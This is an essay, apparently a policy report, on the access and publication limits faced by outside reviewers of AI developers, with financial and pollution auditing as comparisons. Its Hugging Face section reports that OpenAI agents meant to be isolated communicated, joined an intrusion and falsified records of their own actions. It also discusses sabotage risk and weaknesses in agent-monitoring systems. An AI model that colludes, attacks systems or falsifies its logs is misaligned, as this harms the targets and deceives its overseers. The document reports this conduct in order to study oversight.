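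The second review covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Sabotage here means actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) states that the reviewers saw the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and that Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

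Anthropic marked five cuts in the public text, attributing four to intellectual property and the fifth to public safety. METR broadly accepted these reasons, but noted that one of the first four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the fifth cut also protected Anthropic's operational security. In METR's view, publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic to some degree without helping the public understand the risk much better, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. METR's assessment of the cuts is close to the signed statement on redactions that neither the enacted Illinois law nor the proposed FRONTIER Act requires.

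The marked redactions are a poor measure of what the public didn't learn, because Anthropic also told METR things that it had never put in the report. Rules about redactions don't cover such omissions. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power, but the scan had failed to run on 4% of them, and staff had made a basic check of those by hand. One set of sabotage experiments also had flaws in its method that probably made the model look more capable than it was. METR published both facts, but it didn't review whether Anthropic had been right to leave out the other things it said in private.

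Because the process was a pilot, Anthropic could block the review altogether as well as redact parts of it. It made little use of these powers. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed since the previous model. People would probably have noticed a veto, since METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the report. METR hoped that future agreements would let companies redact reviews but not veto them.

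METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published both versions of its review, so readers can see what it originally objected to. If METR had published only the second version, readers would have thought Anthropic's original case was stronger than it was.

METR agreed with Anthropic on the main question, that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

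The same difficulty came up in May, when METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on models automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR found the evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

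These frank reviews show that an outside reviewer can publish serious criticism of a company that could have vetoed it. But an auditor who had to sign before release would not have had the later evidence and, by METR's reasoning, should have refused to endorse the conclusion about automated research. An official who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not know this.

METR also benefited from its earlier involvement. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) records that METR's sources for the May review included the five redacted passages it had seen earlier. A new reviewer would have had to ask for them. Rotating auditors gives up this advantage, though rotation is probably still worthwhile when an official doubts the first auditor's work.

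METR continued the series on 20 October and 5 November, when it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report, according to METR's list of updates.

### Agreements that let a company leave quietly

METR's terms with other developers have varied. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, the published report left out details of a checklist of assurances, some long extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed these cuts in an online discussion and said that none had affected the conclusions or the tone. He thought it was reasonable for a company to review a document that nobody intended as formal oversight.

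In 2026 METR tried assessing several companies together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the terms as better than earlier ones, which required METR to submit some reports for approval. But a participant could leave silently at any time before approving the use of its nonpublic information. Participants could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redacted material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

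METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot for "robust accountability". If five companies join such an exercise and the one with the worst results leaves, the public sees four tolerable results and never learns about the fifth. The published findings may all be accurate, but nobody can use them to estimate how the whole industry is doing. Voluntary reviews in general have the same problem, because a developer that expects a bad review can decline it.

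### The Hugging Face investigation

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was harder for outsiders to investigate because OpenAI's own agents had carried it out and OpenAI was still working out how. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, who was under contract to METR. They published their results on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Redwood posted the same text on its own site, so readers could easily mistake this single outside investigation of the agents' behaviour for two.

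METR took no fee from OpenAI, but the team used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and gave the team about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team's early drafts raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and raised the total to about 1,300. Without the return visits, the report would have rested on fewer than a quarter of those transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for the added access, as METR acknowledged, but it could have refused.

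A month before publishing, METR listed what a thorough investigation of this kind would need. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, the team got most of the records and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. It could not search the training data or run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

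The agreed scope was also narrow. The seven questions concerned what the agents did and why, including one, requested by OpenAI, about whether the test's design had contributed. The team did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs, all of which a regulator would probably ask about first.

OpenAI's separate account of the incident, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, mentions the METR and Redwood assessment and help from the security company CrowdStrike. METR had not seen the report before it came out and did not check its claims, so the outside review doesn't confirm OpenAI's version.

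The team's published findings were unflattering. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, although the team found only small-scale examples of this.

OpenAI let the team describe the scope and terms of its work, but could redact any other nonpublic information. It limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while METR's private report to OpenAI had more than 100. It also removed some quantities to protect intellectual property. According to a statement at the front of the published version, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes a cut.

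Reviewers' dependence on developers is a more troubling influence, because redaction marks don't reveal it. In a footnote, METR wrote that it depends on good working relationships with companies and had worried that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. These considerations affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its substantive claims. METR was unusually open about this, but the problem is probably common. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's new auditor laws, says evaluators have told her that they must watch what they say "because we want them to let us back in." The article also describes a letter from more than 200 researchers and evaluators who want evaluators to have full editorial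 control.

The team also had too much material to read unaided, so it relied heavily on AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Other copies of that model had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the team. Reviewers who use a developer's own model to read the developer's records may miss whatever that model hides or misunderstands, and human spot checks only partly solve this.

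### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is a public body funded by the British government, so the government already has anything the institute finds when it tests a model. The remaining question is how much the institute tells everyone else.

In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published under its former name, the institute said it would publish only a selection of results and keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. Its first results, published in May 2024, described what five leading models could do but identified them only by colour, so readers could not tell whose model had done worst. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart jointly published evaluations of named models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

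Developers receive more detail from outside reviews than the public does. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how UK AISI tested the company's protections against biological misuse, with access that included unreleased versions. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, some of which led to repairs, but the public was not told what each weakness was.

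The institute can reasonably withhold the details, but it could still say how many of the weaknesses were serious and how many remained when the developer released the model.

Outsiders don't know whether a developer can block one of the institute's reports, since the detailed testing agreements appear to be confidential. The institute has published awkward material about its own work, including a report on agents' unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing, which METR's Hugging Face investigation links to. But the institute needs developers' agreement for deep access, so its staff still face the worry that Bauer-Kahan described, even though they are publicly paid.

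### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026 and promised that they could publish their findings. Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has already lost the game on safety. Lilian Edwards expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

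Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carries NPR's reporting.

Agreeing on terms was harder. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. On 14 October, METR publicly asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

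Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the removed material.

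This is a clear improvement on the general veto that Anthropic held in March, but it applies only to METR. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow studies and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August report, is in the lowest tier. It has some of the weakest rights even though it is examining one of the most dangerous subjects, perhaps because findings on that subject are also the riskiest to publish.

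Anthropic compares the METR arrangement to the permanent examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is flattering, because bank examiners work for a public authority and a bank can't remove them. They report to that authority and mostly keep their findings from the public, whereas METR reports to the public, and neither UA.News nor Reuters mentions any duty to report to a government. METR might well warn officials if it discovered an imminent danger, but an IVO under the proposed FRONTIER Act would have to refer the matter within 72 hours.

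The ban on seeing model architecture may make it harder to assess a model's risks. A source told Reuters that what companies treat as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to those risks. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people monitor them, and some researchers fear new designs that would do more of the reasoning without writing it out. METR can see how much a model writes down, but it would have more trouble judging whether the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, or whether the next design will eliminate it.

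In OpenAI's first embedding, a pilot, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks testing the company's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, METR reported on 22 October. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. OpenAI told the newspaper that it would announce continuing collaborations "imminently".

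| Review | Who paid | Access | Developer's control over publication | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | No fee | Unredacted risk report, answers to questions | General veto and redaction | Five passages of Anthropic's report; one detail about training |
| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face, August 2026 | No fee; about $400,000 in credits | About 1,300 transcripts, nine researchers; not the main model | Could redact any nonpublic information except scope and terms | Most verbatim reasoning; some quantities |
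| UK AI Security Institute, since 2024 | British government | By agreement; has included unreleased safeguards | Unknown | Test methods; detailed weaknesses |
| METR inside Anthropic, since October 2026 | No fee, under METR's general policy | Similar to Anthropic's risk staff; not architecture, customer data or privileged material | Narrow redactions, no veto | Depends on each report |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | No fee, under METR's general policy | Three weeks testing one system | Redaction | Some findings |

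### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access to staff does little to help outside evaluators if the staff are afraid to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post, which adds, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

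OpenAI told Wang that the reason in her case was her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had asked the company to remove it.

OpenAI says that all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ, one of OpenAI's research leaders wrote in an internal memo that they "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in a letter from the three, who had urged the company to keep working with outside researchers.

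According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI began looking for a leak after The Information, a technology news site, published a story on 1 September about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear, which Korbak called a basic security practice. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies being the source, and all three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

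The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have proof that it can't publish without exposing the secrets it is trying to protect, but a company with a pretext could say the same. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi observes that OpenAI alleged a further breach of trust without saying whether it had told the researchers what the breach was. Disappearing messages are consistent with either account, and they are a bad way to communicate with an auditor, who needs a record of what staff said.

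Whoever is right, future reviewers may learn less from employees. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He is not neutral, but employees who don't know which conversation might get them fired have reason to say as little as possible. The next review team might interview nine people and learn much less, yet its report would look the same. The enacted Illinois law protects safety staff who report violations, but it may not protect those who answer an auditor's questions honestly without reporting a violation.

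Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff can deal with auditors. Anthropic's agreement partly does this by encouraging employees to share information with METR, except for a few listed categories. A fuller rule would name the approved channels, require a record of what passes through them, and protect employees from being fired for answering reviewers' questions through them. It would also help an employer in OpenAI's position cite the exact clause an employee had broken.

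## Financial auditing: inspectors who publish only part of what they find

The United States already has a public body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It reads these private firms' working papers, and the law sets which of its criticisms it must withhold and for how long. Congress created the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and investors learned that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. Until then, accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another.

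Under the Act, which is still in force, the board registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and disciplines firms that break the rules. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, so the inspectors' salaries don't depend on the firms they inspect. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

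### The board's position in late 2026

The PCAOB still operates separately from the SEC as of 4 December 2026, but with a smaller budget, fewer staff and mostly new leaders. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and handed its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. It also approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million for the board, 9.4% less than the year before, according to an SEC release (2026). The board expected to end 2026 with 817 staff, 47 fewer than in December 2025, according to its *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*.

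Some of the board's disciplinary work may also move to the SEC, which has set up its own group to investigate auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) treats the group as a possible sign that the SEC will take over as the main enforcer, but Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group* points out that the SEC has announced no transfer and that the board keeps its powers.

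One argument for a transfer is that the board must keep its disciplinary cases confidential until they end. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, says accounting firms respond by dragging cases out, so the public may learn of misconduct only years later.

### How an inspection works

The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller firms at least once every three years. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) covers one of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), whose clients together make up about 80% of the American stock market by value.

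Inspectors selected 64 of KPMG's audits, mostly of accounts for 2024. They chose 48 because of risk, such as a high chance of a serious error in the accounts, and 12 at random, so that no partner could be sure of avoiding inspection. A special team chose the other four in order to examine particular topics, including work that the firm had sent to offshore service centres. The inspectors read only part of each audit, usually the most complex or riskiest areas and those where auditors often fail.

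Inspectors also examine the firm as a whole, including its training, independence, and how it accepts clients and pays its partners, as National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now* explains.

When inspectors think an audit fell short, they describe the problem in a written comment, and the firm replies. The firm later receives a draft of the whole report and has 30 days to challenge it before the board. After the board issues the final report, the firm has up to 30 more days to ask the SEC to review any finding. The SEC may refuse. If it accepts, it should overturn a finding only if the finding was arbitrary and capricious, which is hard to show. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, describes this process in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026).

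The inspectors have no direct access to the client's managers or books, so they work from the records the auditor kept and what the client has published. An inspector can therefore see that an auditor accepted a suspicious invoice without asking questions, but often can't find out whether the invoice was forged.

### What a deficiency means

The published *deficiency rate* is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The opinion may be about the client's accounts or its internal controls, which are the procedures it uses to prevent and catch errors.

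The accounts can be correct even if the audit was deficient. For example, an auditor might approve a warehouse's stock figures without checking the stock, and every box might still be there.

One of KPMG's deficient audits in 2025 was of a financial company that held assets for its customers. Access to the assets required passwords stored on mobile devices. KPMG tested this arrangement using transactions the company made after its financial year ended. It did nothing more to establish that the company had the devices and passwords at year end, the date that mattered for the accounts. The assets may have been safe, but KPMG didn't have enough evidence to know.

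The inspectors found eight deficient audits at KPMG that year, none of which led to restated accounts or a withdrawn opinion. In each of the two previous years, one inspected client corrected an error in its accounts. The deficiency rate mainly measures how often auditors sign opinions without enough evidence, and it would be a poor estimate of how often investors receive false accounts.

In three of the eight audits, KPMG was auditing the client for the first time. Inspectors may select first audits because they are risky, so this doesn't prove that auditors do worse with new clients. But it is a reason to expect weak work in Illinois in 2028, when every statutory audit of a frontier developer will be the first of its kind.

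### The public part and the secret part

The board publishes deficiencies in individual audits, but identifies the client only by a letter and an industry. The company with the mobile devices is "Issuer B – Financials", so its shareholders can't tell that the report is about their company. The firm is free to tell the client's audit committee, which is the group of directors who oversee the audit. Kramer advises those committees to ask.

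This anonymity is reasonable as long as a deficiency in the audit is weak evidence of errors in the client's accounts. If the board named the company, its share price might fall because its auditor was careless. But anonymity also prevents shareholders who would like a better auditor from learning that they need one.

The Act gives stronger protection to criticisms of a firm's *quality control*, the systems, such as training and supervision, that are supposed to make all its audits sound. The board may not publish these criticisms unless the firm fails to address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. The public version of the KPMG report doesn't show whether there were any.

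The PCAOB does publish withheld findings when firms fail to fix quality-control problems in time, and in a 2026 release it announced that it had published further portions of two earlier reports for this reason. Publication can come long after the twelve-month deadline. Deloitte became the first Big Four firm to have withheld findings published in October 2011, when the board released criticisms from a May 2008 report.

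The PCAOB's arrangement is much better than the Illinois rule that lets an AI developer redact the state's copy of its audit report. PCAOB inspectors write the criticisms themselves, so the firm can't hide them from the regulator, and the chance to keep them from the public gives the firm a reason to fix the problems. But the board alone decides whether a firm has done enough. If the board is too easily satisfied, the criticisms stay secret for good, and outsiders can't see what it let pass.

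That weakness may soon matter more. The board's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspections to focus less on individual audits and more on firms' quality-control systems, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. This shift is based on the board's new standard, QC 1000, which takes effect on 15 December 2026. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* reports that in September the board removed a requirement that the largest firms have an external quality-control function. The SEC approved the amendments in November.

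It makes sense to inspect a firm's quality control systems because they affect all of its audits. But the law keeps criticisms of quality control secret, while deficiencies in audits are made public. If inspectors spend more of their time on quality control, the public may learn less even if the inspectors learn just as much. The Financial Times' *US regulator's change of tack comes with risk of obscuring audit flaws* (2026) raised a similar concern in July. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), Logothetis has said the change could lead the board to inspect more individual audits, which would reduce the problem.

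### The latest deficiency rates

The board published its 2025 results for the six largest firms on 13 August 2026. The rates below come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
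| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% | 256 |

The latest figures undo a recent rise in the Big Four's combined rate, which went from 12% in 2020 to 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*.

These rates don't show what share of a firm's audits are deficient, because inspectors deliberately seek out risky audits. At KPMG, all eight deficient audits were ones inspectors had chosen for their risk. None of the 12 chosen at random was deficient, but 12 audits are too few to prove much. Even if 22% of a firm's audits were deficient, a random sample of 12 would include no deficient audits about one time in twenty.

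Kramer finds the drop to 8% too good to be true. He calculates that random variation would produce such an improvement about one time in 14,000, and that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. He also noticed that the board dated all four Big Four reports the same day in 2025 but spread them over nine weeks in 2026, with EY's last. One explanation, which Kramer admits is speculation, is that firms persuaded the new board to remove findings that its staff had proposed. Logothetis worked at EY for 40 years, and the SEC's chief accountant is a former EY partner. It is not public whether either stepped aside from decisions about EY. EY credits the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

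His calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it can't show whether the cause was better auditing, the selection of easier audits or more lenient inspectors. Rates have also fallen suddenly before. PwC's deficiency rate fell from 30% in 2019 to 1.9% in 2020, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB 2021 inspection reports*. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved in 2025, and in October the board's staff reported better results across a broad range of firms, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*. However, an international survey of audit regulators found that problems had become more common since 2022, and that 2025 was slightly worse than 2024 (Accounting Today, *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*).

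Kramer's suspicion is unproven, but outsiders cannot rule it out because the law keeps the draft reports and the firms' challenges confidential. If the board published how many findings its staff proposed and how many remained in the final reports, readers could at least see whether the gap had widened. The board could do this without naming a client or describing a finding, though Congress might first have to amend the confidentiality rules.

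### Whether inspection improves audits

Deficiency rates can't settle whether inspection works, since the inspectors produce them. Researchers have instead looked at what auditors and investors do.

Some of the best evidence on whether inspection improves audits comes from abroad, because several governments refused to admit American inspectors. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors whom the board could inspect with auditors whom it couldn't, all with foreign clients listed in the United States. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business, and they more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The two groups hadn't differed in these ways before inspectors gained access, which makes it less likely that existing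 differences between the countries explain the results.

DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, examined how individual audit firms changed as their inspection results varied. After inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm gave more clients an unfavourable opinion on their controls. The extra unfavourable opinions went to clients whose accounts did contain errors, which suggests that the firms were not merely protecting themselves. Audit fees also rose, probably because the auditors were doing more work.

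*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) compares companies that the new system reached at different times. Share prices responded more strongly to earnings announcements once a company's auditor came under public oversight, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

The evidence on publication is thinner. *Regulatory Oversight and Auditor Market Share* (Aobdia and Shroff, 2017) found that foreign auditors gained roughly 4% to 6% in market share after the board published its inspection reports on them. Clients apparently valued an inspected auditor. *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* (Nagy, 2014) found that audit firms lost market share after the board released its previously secret criticisms of their quality control. Clients therefore seem to act on this information when they get it. But some of the loss might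 have happened anyway, because a firm that ignores its regulator for a year may be losing clients for other reasons.

Losing clients doesn't necessarily lead a firm to do better audits. Boone, Khurana and Raman (2015) studied Deloitte after the board publicly disciplined it in 2007 over a single audit. They found that Deloitte had more trouble keeping and attracting clients than the rest of the Big Four and that its fees grew more slowly, but they detected no change in the quality of its audits.

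Together, the studies provide fairly good evidence that inspection improves auditing and weaker evidence that publication does. None of them shows how many false accounts either has prevented.

### The KPMG leak

In the mid-2010s, KPMG had the worst inspection results of the Big Four. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB inspector, who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect that year. A second PCAOB employee joined the firm soon after. A third, who was still at the board and hoped for a job at KPMG, passed on information about the next two years' inspections.

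Senior people at KPMG used the lists to have staff review and revise the working papers for the chosen audits, so that the inspectors would find fewer deficiencies. The firm had already issued its opinions on those audits. A KPMG partner reported the scheme internally in early 2017, and the firm then told the regulators.

In June 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and agreed to pay the SEC $50 million. The settlement also covered auditors' sharing of answers to internal training tests, some of which an earlier SEC order about a bad audit had required.

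Inspection deters poor auditing because firms don't know which audits will be checked. The leaked list removed that uncertainty, so KPMG could tidy about 50 files and leave hundreds of others unchanged. Its deficiency rate could then have fallen without any improvement in its auditing, and the board would have published the lower rate in good faith.

The board's random selections did not protect it, because the list included them too. It might have helped to choose audits later, tell fewer people, and stop inspectors from taking jobs at firms they had recently inspected. Copying every file on the day the firm signed its opinion would also have helped, because inspectors could then have seen any later changes.

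### What carries over to AI

AI officials will face a similar temptation to take jobs in the industry, because the people qualified to inspect an AI auditor are the ones its rivals and clients most want to hire. If officials inspected every audit, there would be no list of selected audits to steal, but an auditor could still benefit from knowing which tests the officials planned to repeat.

A legislature could copy the board's power to read working papers, as the proposed FRONTIER Act would for IVOs, without waiting for AI auditing to mature. It could also copy the deadline on secrecy, but would need a shorter one. A public report on KPMG's audits of 2024 accounts appeared in August 2026. A developer may replace its leading model several times in that time, so a criticism kept secret for a further year would often concern a model no longer in use.

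Cost need not be an obstacle to AI inspections. The board projected that it would inspect 930 audits in 2024, according to the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*. If it inspected the same number in 2026, its budget for that year would come to about $390,000 per inspected audit, including the cost of writing standards and disciplining firms. Each AI inspection would probably cost more, because inspectors would need computing power and scarce experts, but there would be very few.

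Replacing the client's name with a letter wouldn't conceal its identity. People in the industry would recognise "Developer B" from a report that said it released a model in May and keeps its weights in three data centres. Officials would have to decide openly whether to name the developer or withhold the finding.

The most serious difference is that AI safety auditing lacks standards. PCAOB inspectors cite the paragraph of the auditing standard that the firm broke. KPMG can dispute what its staff did, but it can hardly dispute that it had to test controls over an important account. An official who reviews an adequacy assessment has no such paragraph to cite. However, a government could require auditors to file a test plan before they begin, and inspectors could then at least check whether the auditors followed it.

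Deficiency rates would be almost useless if inspectors reviewed only a few audits. Suppose they find two deficient audits among five in the first year and none among five in the second. If audit quality stayed the same and the two deficient audits fell at random among the ten, both would fall in the first year about 22% of the time. EY's improvement can be distinguished from luck only because inspectors reviewed 64 audits in each year.

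Researchers could study the PCAOB's effects because thousands of listed companies publish accounts every year, and some later correct them or go bankrupt. An AI regulator would have no comparable record of which opinions turned out to be wrong. It could get some evidence by giving each auditor a model in which officials have planted weaknesses and counting how many the auditor finds.

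## What happened when other industries relied on delegated auditors

Studies of accounting inspections have to judge audits by indirect signs, because nobody knows the true accounts of every company. Pollution audits are easier to check, because somebody else can measure the soot from a factory's boiler again a few days after the auditor does. Four economists used such repeat measurements in a randomised trial of a delegated audit system.

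### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, one of India's most industrial states, began requiring factories with high pollution potential to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the factory's smoke and waste water, and sends a report to the factory and the state pollution board. Under the rules, an audit firm can serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board can strike off an auditor who files false reports.

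*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. So many auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the figures.

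The researchers and the pollution board put all 473 eligible factories around two large cities into a two-year trial. They left 240 factories, chosen at random, under the old rules. For the other 233 they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised money for, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. That was enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
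- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some factories audited under the old rules, so the researchers could measure how inaccurate the auditors' reports were in each group.

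Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particulates from boilers, and put 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found that 59% of factories exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal under the old rules and about 5% under the new ones.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and the researchers found that the same firm reported more pollution under the new rules. Better firms joining the new scheme therefore doesn't explain the difference. Some cheating continued under the new rules. Auditors put 39% of their particulate readings just below the limit, while the colleges found only 14% of readings there.

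The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old rules. The drop was mostly in water pollution and came mainly from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This fits the board's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the measured drop, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

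The trial can't show how much the back-checks achieved by themselves, because the four changes were introduced together, but there are some clues. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay was first linked to accuracy, although other things could have changed at the same time. Audit firms that had recently faced a back-check also became more accurate at factories under the old rules, apparently because they thought a check could happen anywhere. But Duflo and colleagues argue that back-checks alone would give auditors only a weak reason to be honest, since a reputation for leniency would still win them clients. Random assignment alone would also fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

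In Gujarat, combining repeat measurements with auditors who could neither win nor lose business by pleasing the factory reduced false reports by 80%. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, the developer would still choose and pay its IVO, so the 80% figure is not a forecast for the Act's repeat tests.

### Boeing and delegated certification

Unlike the Gujarat auditors, who worked for separate firms, many of the people who check new aircraft for the American government work for the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises companies such as Boeing to run units of their own employees who act for the agency. These delegates review designs and test results, and certify that parts of the aircraft meet the rules. The FAA decides which questions to delegate and issues the final certificate.

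As in AI, the FAA delegates because it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself. But an outside AI auditor that falls out with a developer loses one client, while a delegate who falls out with Boeing may lose a career. Delegates also know far more than any outside auditor, because they sit in the meetings and can read the test data. Delegation still failed at Boeing, which suggests that access isn't enough to make it work.

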